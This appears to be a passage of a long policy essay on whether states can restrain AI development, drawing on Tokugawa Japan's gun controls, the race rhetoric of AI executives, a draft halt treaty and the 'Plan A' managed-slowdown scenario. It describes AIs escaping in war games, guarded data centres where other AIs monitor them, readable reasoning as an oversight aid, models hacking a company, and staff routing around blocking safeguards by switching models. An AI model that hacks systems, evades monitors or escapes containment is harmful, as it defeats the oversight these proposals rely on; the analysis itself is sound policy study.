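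Japan's government could not control foreigners. In 1853 US Commodore Matthew Perry arrived to open Japan to trade, with steamships that could move against the wind. By Dafoe's account, Perry showed what his cannon could do to the shore and gave the Japanese white flags to wave when they wanted a bombardment to stop. He promised to return in a year with more ships.

Some Japanese had seen the danger coming. One scholar argued in 1825 that Japan could resist foreign influence only with foreign weapons, and another criticised the capital's coastal defences in 1842. But the shogunate was by then too weak to rearm the country without also strengthening the lords it feared. Fifteen years of upheaval followed Perry's visit, ending in the Meiji Restoration of 1868. The new government, under the emperor, set out to learn everything it could from Western industry.

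The outcome fits equally well with the prediction that a stronger state will eventually end another state's restraint and the view that restraint lasts as long as rivals stay away. Dafoe combines the two, calling Japan's choice "time limited" by how long the West was willing to leave the country alone. Wiblin added that the sea gave Japan room to hold back that a country on the steppes of Asia would not have had.

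For AI, how long a delay lasts matters more than whether it eventually ends. A pause for safety research might need only a few years, and Japan's policy lasted more than 200. But it lasted that long because the sea protected Japan and Europeans were not interested in forcing the country open. An American pause would have neither protection, because the best Chinese developers are only months behind.

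Japan's case is weaker evidence about the effects of giving up weapons than it first appears. Perry's advantage came from steam power and heavy industry. His ships would still have outgunned Japan even if its smiths had gone on making thousands of matchlocks a year. Japan's long isolation from industrial development explains its weakness better than its gun laws do.

Japan also recovered. It could no longer keep to itself, but it stayed independent and became a major military power within a few decades. It got a second chance, which people who fear losing an AI race often assume the loser would not get. They may be right about superintelligence.

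### Why undoing is harder than abstaining

According to a separate argument, a state that could have declined a technology at the start may be unable to withdraw it once people use it, even if the state faces no hostile rival.

One argument that competing states cannot hold back a technology is that knowledge of it persists. A government can destroy machines, but designs and skilled people remain. AI is an extreme case because a trained model is a computer file, and nobody can recall the copies once a developer has published it. But the capacity to produce something can shrink even when the knowledge survives. In Sakai, Japan, the number of gunsmiths fell from a peak of 82 to about 20 by 1715. Training frontier models takes large numbers of advanced chips, so a government could slow a return to the frontier by closing the chip factories, though old models would still circulate.

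People also come to depend on the tool. In the 1680s the shogun Tsunayoshi tightened the rules on guns across Japan, but farmers still had to keep animals out of their fields, and later officials encouraged villages to request as many guns as their crops needed. A company that faces attacks by AI can depend on AI in a similar way. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that, according to Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, his staff tried to defend the company with American models. The models' safeguards blocked them, so they used a freely available Chinese model instead. If Hugging Face had given up AI, it would have had to face the attack without that help.

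Finally, the first country to shut down its AI systems would lose output immediately, and the companies and workers who relied on them would protest. Some of the benefits would come later, and rivals that had kept their systems would share them. A country that never adopted the technology would also forgo gains, but it would face less organised opposition because no businesses would depend on it yet.

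The clearest case of Japan giving up guns came after 1945, when the Allied occupation authorities ordered the government to disarm civilians. According to Enomoto, officials had collected about 780,000 rifles and hunting guns and nearly 900,000 swords by the end of March 1946. Occupation troops inspected homes in some areas, and the police even spread rumours that the troops had special detectors. Japan kept strict gun laws after it regained its independence. So a society can give up a technology that people have owned for centuries, but Japan did so because a victorious army, which kept its own guns, forced it to.

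Governments have also withdrawn some civilian products, such as leaded petrol, without an occupation, so undoing a technology is not always this hard. If undoing a technology is usually harder than abstaining from it, the best time for restraint is before people build their lives and businesses around it. Dafoe similarly thinks a society about to invest heavily in new infrastructure should first ask whether the investment will make it harder to choose a different path later.

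### The argument in Silicon Valley and Washington

Alex Karp and Nicholas Zamiska make the argument from rivalry in their book *The Technological Republic*. Karp runs Palantir, a company that sells software to armed forces. In a passage quoted in The New Atlantis, he and Zamiska write that America's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about technologies with critical military uses. "They will proceed." If Karp and Zamiska are right, an American debate about whether to build such a technology can only delay the United States.

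Other executives add that the winner's politics will shape the world. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that either America's "democratic vision" of AI or China's authoritarian one will prevail, and that "there is no third option". The investor Marc Andreessen calls Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". *Artificial intelligence, international competition, and the balance of power* (2018) treats his remark as a sign of a belief spreading well beyond Russia.

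Many of these speakers have something to sell. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Palantir won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion while Karp was warning about China. It also says that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched a vast secret AI programme, and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Bellafiore thinks we shouldn't dismiss such warnings as publicity, because the dilemma they describe is real. He is right that a speaker's motive does not refute the argument. But the argument depends on what China will do, and people who profit from alarm about China are unreliable sources on that.

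President Trump made a version of this argument in September 2026. On September 12, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Reporters in Ireland asked Trump about it the next day. According to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC13 Houston, he said "we can put guardrails" but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins".

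David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, told the executives that they set the pace themselves and could simply agree not to build superintelligence. This is hard to reconcile with Trump's answer, because American companies that stopped together would still have Chinese competitors. Altman's position is also in tension with what Roytburg reports he told the UN Security Council later that month, that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again.

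On September 24, hours before he appeared with Xi Jinping at the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" Xi sounded more open to limits. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) quotes him as saying that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The two leaders agreed to set up a system to warn each other about serious AI incidents. But Trump remained reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

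In May, his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that China was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). On this view, a state can race and still want an agreement, since its lead gives it something to bargain with.

### If every rival holds back

Trump's worry about losing the lead, like the rest of the argument from rivalry, is about one state holding back alone. To rule out restraint by all the rivals together, supporters would have to show that the rivals cannot reach an agreement or cannot keep one. Dafoe's theory only partly supports this. It suggests that an agreement would have to include every state that could gain by staying outside it, and would remain vulnerable to newcomers. The shoguns' controls, for example, restrained the Japanese lords but did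 not stop Perry. But selection works on differences in power between societies, and a technology that nobody has creates no such difference.

No authority can enforce an agreement between the United States and China as the shogun could among Japan's lords, so each country would need its own reasons to comply and its own way to check that the other was complying.

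## The case that AI is not a race with one winner

The argument from rivalry holds only if the first country to develop advanced AI could dictate terms to everyone else. Several writers accept that states compete over AI but doubt that coming first would bring that much power. If they are right, a country can regulate AI or develop it more slowly without losing its independence, though it would lose some sales and influence.

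### Electricity and the atomic bomb

Scott Alexander made this case in 2023, in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. He pointed out that Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but his descendants do not rule the world, and every developed country now has electricity. Cars and computers followed the same pattern. Henry Ford's company is still influential, but Toyota is just as important, and the world's centre of chip manufacturing is Taiwan. If AI is like these technologies, a country two years behind has slightly worse AI and can catch up by stealing what it lacks.

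Nuclear weapons were different because a country either has them or does not. Alexander thinks AI would resemble them only if it crossed a threshold and began improving itself so fast that a six-month lead became overwhelming overnight. He doubts this will happen, because AI research often has to wait for compute. If it did, nobody would have time to correct the system at one level before it reached the next, and its makers would very probably lose control of it. Alexander objects to the inconsistency of people who dismiss the danger on the grounds that AI is just another technology, then reject any delay on the grounds that the race is too important to lose.

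He also argues that if superintelligence did stay under control, it would hardly matter whether Xi Jinping, Joe Biden or Mark Zuckerberg owned it, since there would be plenty for everyone. This argument relies heavily on the winner's generosity, and no government is likely to plan on that.

Alexander's comparison with electricity is incomplete because it counts only developed countries. Countries that industrialised late were often at the mercy of those that industrialised early, as Japan was when Perry's steamships arrived. But Japan was decades behind, so the comparison supports going somewhat slower than a rival much better than it supports doing without the technology. It also omits a case between Alexander's two, in which AI progress never becomes runaway but is so fast that being one year behind is like being decades behind in steam power.

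### How rivals catch up

Leads in AI have been short partly because the leaders publish or release so much of their work. Arbel and Tokson point out that Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and that OpenAI then used it to overtake Google. Knowledge has also passed in both directions between the United States and China. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Llama, a model Meta had released for others to use, and Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had made R1.

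Distillation lets a follower learn even from a leader that publishes nothing. Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Arbel and Tokson add that DeepSeek's V3 model repeatedly identifies itself as ChatGPT, though training on ChatGPT conversations posted online could also cause this. They also expect spying, because private data centres are easier targets than the classified buildings that hold nuclear secrets.

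They admit that some leads last. In stealth aircraft and in the extreme ultraviolet lithography that prints the most advanced chips, the leaders have stayed ahead for decades. Those leads depend on factories, huge investment and skills that engineers learn on the job, none of which a rival can get by copying files. AI also depends partly on such things, since developers need the chips. But Alexander uses the stealth bomber as an example of a technology race that nobody needed to win. He has a point, because the United States kept its lead for decades without being able to dictate terms to China or Russia.

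Some American officials now define winning commercially. Transformer quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, as saying that the United States wins if "the world runs on the American technology stack". Arbel and Tokson doubt that the leader in a contest for customers could keep them, because AI has few network effects, meaning that a chatbot does not become much more useful to one person when others join. Users can switch to a cheaper model, and many do not need the most capable one.

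### Adoption as the slower step

A country also has to put its AI to use. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. Two of them had called AI a "normal" technology in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They counted electricity and the internet as normal too, so they did not mean that AI was minor.

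Kapoor and his co-authors use medicine as an example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but patients will not get them sooner if clinical trials still take years. They want researchers to study next whether trials could safely become quicker. They criticise people who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles, including many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics. They equally criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed and try to protect them from AI. In their view, slowing change can provide valuable time but should not become a goal in itself.

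They are writing about how societies adapt to AI, not how states compete over it, but their view also has a consequence for that competition. If a country's hospitals, factories and ministries take years to reorganise around AI, a six-month lead in models adds little to its power during that time. A country with slightly worse models could even gain more by adopting them faster.

China's published plans are consistent with this view. According to Transformer, China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through industry and does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The latest five-year plan says only that China will "explore development paths" towards AGI. The government also has not gathered the country's compute into one place, as a state project to build AGI would require. It may have aims it has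 not published, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. But there is little public evidence that the Chinese state is racing to build it in the way Washington describes.

### The race story as lobbying

AI companies have done much to spread the description of AI as a race. Transformer traces this to at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won a $249 million defence contract in 2022.

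Companies have also used the story against particular laws. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers test their most powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on the Trump administration's AI plan and cited competition with China as a reason to loosen copyright rules on training data.

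Transformer's main funder, Open Philanthropy, has interests in this dispute too, as the article discloses. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, has close links to Anthropic and funded some of the research groups that shaped the Biden administration's limits on chip exports to China.

When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development in September 2026, critics saw self-interest in that as well. According to cnBeta's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026), they argued that strict rules would burden small competitors and open-source projects more than large companies with money and lawyers. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) share some of this suspicion but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Companies can profit from talk of either a race or a slowdown, so their motives are weak evidence of how much a lead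 is worth.

### War and hacking

A modest lead in AI may matter a great deal in a war already under way. Arbel and Tokson report that Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, has ordered the armed forces to build AI into a range of systems, arguing that moving too slowly is riskier than using AI that does not reliably do what people intend. Alexander concedes that AI might tip the balance of "a badly timed war". Armies at war also reorganise much faster than hospitals, so the delays that Kapoor and his co-authors describe offer less protection here.

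The drones show that a country at war would find it very hard to do without them, but because both sides have them, they don't show that one side can win outright. Such a country could still regulate chatbots, hiring software and much else at home while its army bought drones.

Hacking is harder to separate from the rest of AI, because models that write software well can also find ways to break into it. The attack on Hugging Face showed that one country's limits on its own models can hamper people defending themselves. The company's staff could use a Chinese model instead, but a government under attack by China might not want to rely on one.

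Whether such advantages threaten a state with conquest depends on its other defenses. In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen argue that a gap with a rival matters only if it is large enough to undermine American security. They think nuclear deterrence keeps the United States safe even if China leads in AI. Arbel and Tokson similarly doubt that AI could disable China's nuclear forces, many of which are not connected to networks. Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally lack this protection.

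Lonergan and Jensen nevertheless want lighter regulation of AI companies, for the sake of economic growth. Believing that the prize for winning is small removes one reason against holding back, but it does not commit anyone to doing so.

### Whether a lead compounds

The objection that could overturn this position is that AI now helps build better AI, so the leader's advantage might keep growing through what researchers call recursive self-improvement. Dario Amodei takes this seriously enough that on November 30 he proposed that Congress make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained breakthrough model to develop the next one.

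The best evidence for compounding comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and studied research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its findings. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times. It attributed most of the acceleration, with some uncertainty, to AI doing AI research, and saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

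Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of its own progress. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, though AI was automating some parts of the work. On November 29, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he also credited self-improvement for the faster release schedule but did not claim that the process runs without people.

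The lab's figures on code can support either account. AI did most of the work on about 44 percent of code changes in April and 91 percent in September. Yet people still had to guide or contribute to about 88 percent of changes. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) explains that the remaining 12 percent or so needed fewer than three rounds of human instruction.

The accounts may both be right if AI sped up many tasks without shortening the slowest ones. If half the time in a project goes on training runs and experiments that AI cannot speed up, the project would go only twice as fast even if AI did everything else instantly. Things may also have changed between the report and the interview, or Kavukcuoglu may have exaggerated. Faster releases are weak evidence of faster progress. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) scored Neon,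 Google's fourth model in seven weeks, at 61 on its index of model capability, one point above Carbon, an earlier model in the series.

Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns to stop a lead from compounding. As developers have scaled up their models, each equal gain in performance has required multiplying the compute. Kapoor and his co-authors found more direct evidence of a limit when they asked AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. This does not contradict METR, because an assistant that cannot produce a good paper alone may still double the speed of a researcher who can.

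A lead can also grow in value without growing longer. If a country follows the same path as the leader, six months behind, and progress doubles in speed, those six months contain what used to be a year's progress. Across METR's range, they would contain about eight to 18 months' worth. Arbel and Tokson predict that rivals will catch up once their own systems start to improve themselves, but a rival that starts six months later and advances at the same rate stays six months behind. It catches up only if the leader slows down or if it can copy faster than the leader invents.

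Researchers could therefore record how long the best Chinese models take to match each new American one, and how fast the American models improve. If progress doubles in speed and the delay halves, copying is keeping pace, but if the delay stays the same or grows, the gap in capability is widening. To show that self-improvement is widening the gap, they would also have to rule out the simpler explanation that the leader has more chips. Public models are an imperfect guide because the leading companies keep stronger ones to themselves, so assessors would ideally repeat METR's assessment inside both a leading company and a following one.

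The rough figures available now are not reassuring. DeepSeek's R1 came out four months after OpenAI's o1, and almost two years later the best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones. If the whole industry has sped up as METR thinks Anthropic has, the same delay now means a larger gap. But no American company has pulled far ahead of the others. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic held the top three places on Artificial Analysis's index in November. On Artificial Analysis's test of coding agents, Google's Neon scored 59 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 58.

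### When copying works against restraint

Fast copying means a country loses less by slowing down, since it can catch up later, but it also makes dangerous capabilities harder to contain. Kapoor and his co-authors expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want to rely on keeping them out of the wrong hands. They put more weight on resilience, which means preparing society to withstand misuse and accidents.

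However, followers can only copy what a leader has already built. DeepSeek had o1 to aim for, and distillation requires a better model to learn from. If the American companies stopped, their Chinese competitors would lose a source of answers to train on and a guide to which ideas work. They would probably slow down too, although they would keep what they had already learned and could still make their own discoveries. A pause would therefore shrink the leader's lead by less than the length of the pause, but it would not stop a determined follower from eventually building the system the leader had declined to build.

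## The case that rivals can restrain each other

Restraint can last only if the followers hold back as well as the leader. For years, most people who feared AI might destroy humanity assumed this was hopeless. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argued that they had dismissed the idea before examining it, and much of the present debate goes back to her essay.

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thought her colleagues held two projects to different standards. They had spent a decade and a half trying to design a superintelligence so good that it would protect everyone from dangerous ones. Even after that proved very hard, they thought it too ambitious to persuade people not to build the dangerous ones. Grace was not sure that any particular attempt to slow AI would be worth making, and asked only that people consider slowing it as seriously as they considered technical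 research. Besides a worldwide ban, the options she had in mind included moving funding to safer kinds of work and having companies agree on warning signs that would make them stop.

She also criticised a habit of dismissing any obstacle that isn't permanent. Delaying AI by a few years could still be useful, even if nobody can stop it for ever.

Grace thought coordination was more ordinary than people imagined. Nearly everyone avoids eating sand because nobody wants to eat it. Hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, even people who find them beautiful, because it would look odd. The sand example fits states better than the clothes example, since a government that trains an AI system in secret avoids public disapproval. If leaders believed that a superintelligence would probably kill its makers along with everyone else, they would need no treaty to stop them from building it.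 They need one when they disagree about the danger, or when some of them think the gains are worth the risk.

Grace was partly answering Scott Alexander, who had listed reasons for disliking the idea, including that a slowdown would mostly hold back the more careful developers and let reckless ones overtake them. By 2026 Alexander was helping to write a plan for the United States and China to slow down together.

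### What one developer can do alone

Some kinds of restraint don't require rivals to agree. Carlsmith calls this individual restraint, as opposed to collective restraint. His examples are using a lead to do safety work and dropping out of the race.

A developer that drops out of the race can do some good even if everyone else continues. It can put its staff and chips into safety research and share the results with the companies still racing. Its exit also slightly reduces the pressure on them. Nobody has to police individual restraint, so it creates no powerful new authority. By contrast, developers who race to gain a lead, even one they intend to use for safety work, tend to keep everyone's lead short.

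States that want collective restraint have to rely on treaties, inspectors like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, or measures that some states impose on others, such as export controls. Carlsmith adds that any such scheme has to leave room for AI safety research. Shutting down nearly all AI development would be simpler, but it could also stop the research the delay was meant to allow.

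### A draft agreement to halt

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a possible treaty, article by article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the two countries paused, someone else might catch up in a couple of years, so they want every country to join.

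The main limit is on the size of training runs, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Governments would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval in advance. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could add more than 10²³ FLOP of further training to them.

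To enforce these limits, governments would control chips. Anyone whose linked AI chips had more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to keep them in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Running at full speed, 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. Hobbyists could therefore train small models without permission, while a banned run on unmonitored chips would be very slow. Governments would have 120 days to find the larger clusters and move them into declared facilities.

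American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present before a training run in the middle range could start. They would examine the code and data and check that the developer was using only approved methods. The run would need their written permission, which either country's inspectors could refuse. Because each country would do its own checking, neither would have to trust the other or a neutral body. The two countries would also form the first executive council, which could act only if both agreed, so neither could relax a limit alone.

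Limits on compute would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without permission. They therefore propose also banning research that makes general AI systems more capable. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think it is feasible here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to interview them and protect whistleblowers among them.

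The coalition's technical staff could exempt work they considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even if it exceeded the ban's limits. The halt might end once researchers had solved safety problems reliably for years and broadly agreed on which methods worked. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might greatly reduce the danger but might also be too short, so they want an agreement that can last much longer. They accept that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, and an authoritarian government could abuse the powers the agreement created.

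They believed the design would work if governments adopted it in 2025, but warned that governments needed to act before AI could do much of the work of AI research. After that, limits on training would not be enough, and governments would also need much more intrusive controls on how people ran existing models. METR's finding that AI has probably helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic suggests that this point is close or has already passed. A government that adopted the draft now would probably need to make its rules stricter.

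### Plan A's managed slowdown

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a rival design in the form of a story. *AI 2040: Plan A* describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the story's authors give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

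Alexander, who helped write Plan A, explains the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Alexander considers this the easy part because only a few companies can design these chips and only a few factories can make them. The countries would then trace the chips already sold and move nearly all chips, old and new, into licensed data centres called "whitesites", where each side's auditors could see what the other was doing. Plan A estimates that about 1.5 percent of chips would stay hidden.

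In the story, new training stops for about six months in 2029 while the countries install monitoring equipment. From the early 2030s companies train stronger models again, under a capability limit that the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs then work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

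The governments would keep the AIs in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch them for suspicious behaviour and report it to people. Alexander thinks such precautions could contain an AI at the level of a human genius but not a superintelligence. Developers would build superintelligence only once they were confident that it was safe. In the story this happens in 2040, but it could take longer.

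Daily life would still change quickly under Plan A. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo describes an economy that roughly doubles every year. By 2036 or 2037, only 8 percent of Americans still have paid jobs, and the government supports everyone with a dividend. Plan A limits the development of AI but lets it transform daily life, which is almost the reverse of how the Amish limit a technology's effects on daily life and leave its development to others.

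Each government would regulate its own companies. The companies would publish nearly all their research, including how they trained their models, so that the other side could check on them. They would keep the models themselves and customers' conversations private. Kokotajlo hopes this openness would let weaker companies and countries catch up, so that no single company or government controlled all the strongest AI.

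Each country would also be able to destroy the other's new data centres, which would serve as hostages much as the lords' families did under the shoguns. The chips inside would stop working without regular codes from the rival country. In case someone found a way around this, the United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China would build in one such as Canada. Either rival could then seize or destroy the other's chips without attacking its home territory.

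### Why China might accept

Plan A assumes a wise American government but tries to portray every other country realistically. Alexander gives two reasons why China might agree. Its leaders would share Americans' worries about social upheaval and extinction. They would also know that they were losing, so an agreement that enforced a tie would improve their position.

Kokotajlo is more guarded. He told 80,000 Hours that Chinese leaders probably do not take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously yet and probably believe that time is on their side. While they think this way, he does not expect them to want a deal. He thinks accidents like the attack on Hugging Face could change their minds about the danger, and that they might also conclude that America's compute advantage will keep it ahead until somebody builds superintelligence. If he had to choose, he would say that the United States,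 because it is winning, is less likely than China to end up wanting a deal.

A critical post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, questions whether China will ever see itself as losing. China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity generation and much else, and its leaders may not believe that being about eight months behind in AI will ruin them. One of Plan A's authors replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That is true, but both countries have to want the deal at the same time, and whichever thinks it is winning has a reason to wait. Both would have reason to want a deal at once if each feared losing control of its own systems.

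The AI Futures Project has also run about 100 war games in which people play governments, companies and the AIs themselves. In many of them, the United States and China agreed to shut down their data centres, but usually too late, after an AI had escaped. In about ten other games, the players informally agreed at the start to try something like Plan A, and these games went much better on average. War games are weak evidence about real governments, because the players know what the exercise is about and lose nothing if they concede.

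Kokotajlo now wishes the story had started with American law. The government could require companies to use at least 80 percent of their compute to serve customers, leaving at most 20 percent for research and training. He guesses that this would slow progress by a quarter or a half. He expects Chinese companies would slow down too, because they copy so much from American ones. The United States could then ask China to adopt the same rule, and China would have some evidence that the Americans were serious.

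### If the agreement collapses

Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, wants Plan A to succeed but worries about how much compute countries would accumulate during the slowdown. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares this to halting a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. In Plan A, the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and about 100-fold again by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase would make runaway self-improvement by AI about five times as fast. If it would take a year in 2030, it would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

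Plan A relies on the threat to destroy data centres to prevent this. Davidson doubts that a government would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence keeps the peace because each side fears retaliation if it attacks. Under Plan A, the same fear would protect a country that cheated, because the country that caught it would have to strike first and expect to lose its own data centres in return. It would also have to destroy the cheat's chip factories and robots, or the cheat could quickly rebuild. By then, chip factories and robots would make up most of the economy on both sides. The government might prefer to join the race.

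Kokotajlo replies that destroying a rival's computers should have serious consequences for the country that does it, so that countries don't do it over a tariff. They would do it only to stop something they feared even more. If they watched a rival begin runaway AI self-improvement and did nothing, they would presumably have decided that it was probably safe. He admits that they could be wrong, and he thinks Plan A is most likely to fail through regulators approving a dangerous system. His reply also assumes that governments would have time to decide. If self-improvement takes two weeks or less, even a few days of argument could give the cheat enough time to succeed.

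Davidson would instead begin by banning new chip factories and data centres while letting software improve slowly. If the agreement broke down, the rivals would first have to build the compute they lacked. Governments could also add chips later, but would be very unlikely to scrap chips they had already built. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement, who favours a similar approach, thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years.

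Kokotajlo calls Davidson's idea very reasonable but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. If the agreement collapses, a country can destroy a data centre, but it cannot make its rival forget a better training method. He also thinks developers will need spare compute for safety. Today's reasoning models write out much of their working in ordinary language, which lets people monitor it. Future models may be more efficient if they reason in a form people cannot read. A developer with ten times the compute could keep using readable reasoning even if it were less efficient.

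Davidson also worries that if the agreement failed, China would be much better placed to win the race that followed than it was before the deal. In Plan A, the United States has about 80 percent of the world's compute before the deal and China has 8 percent. By 2040 their shares are 35 and 20 percent, and China has read all the American research.

### Disagreements short of collapse

*Is it Actually a Deal?* also points out that the plan details how each country would monitor the other and how each could destroy the other's computers, but includes little on how the two would settle an ordinary dispute. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators are alarmed, and the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until Xi accepts a ban that applies to both countries. The critic asks whether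 the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis".

One author replied that even this arrangement would improve on the present, and invited suggestions for a better one. The critic thinks the gap is hard to fill because any procedure that suited one country would tend to be unacceptable to the other. Scher and colleagues address this in their draft by giving both countries a veto, but a veto works well only if both prefer the existing limits to no agreement.

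The same post warns that if most of the economy runs on AI in monitored data centres, governments could read almost anything that people and businesses ask it. Plan A includes some protection for customers' conversations, but a government could drop that part and keep the rest.

Full openness about research may also be too much to ask. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by a member of METR's staff, strongly favors it. When METR studied risks at the leading AI companies, its researchers had to decide in advance what to ask and justify each question, so they had little chance of finding a problem nobody had thought of. If companies published everything, outside scientists could look for themselves. But the companies would lose very valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead, so the blog predicts that governments will settle for outside audits. Each country would then know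 less about what its rival was doing than it would under full openness.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states could restrain one another without an agreement. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then the head of Scale AI. They named their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other. If one state tried aggressively to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might begin with secret cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Knowing this, no state would try, though states could still develop AI for other purposes.

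Many people object that this would be unstable. A comment under *Is it Actually a Deal?* explains why. It was arguing against Plan A's threats, but the argument applies even more strongly here. Radar can show the United States and Russia that missiles are in the air, and each knows that the other can see them. There is no equivalent signal that an AI project has become dangerous. A government would have to rely on experts who are known to disagree. It might attack a harmless project, or wait until it was too late to stop a harmful one. It might also use the danger as an excuse to cripple a competitor's economy.

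A strike could also start a war. Many American data centres are in northern Virginia, close to Washington, and Kokotajlo fears that Chinese missiles landing there could easily lead to a third world war. This is why Plan A puts new data centres in other countries.

Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that states are already in this position, whether or not they adopt it as a policy. AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage, and a state will consider sabotaging a rival's project if it expects the rival to dominate it. On this view, all governments can do is make the situation safer, for example by agreeing in advance on what would provoke an attack and by building data centres far from cities.

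This is a good argument for taking those precautions, but it does not show that the threat would restrain anyone. A leader who doubted that a rival would dare to strike, or who thought the project was well enough hidden, could go ahead. The threat also works only against projects that frighten other governments, so it would not stop a company from losing control of a system that everybody had considered harmless.

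### A full halt or a managed slowdown

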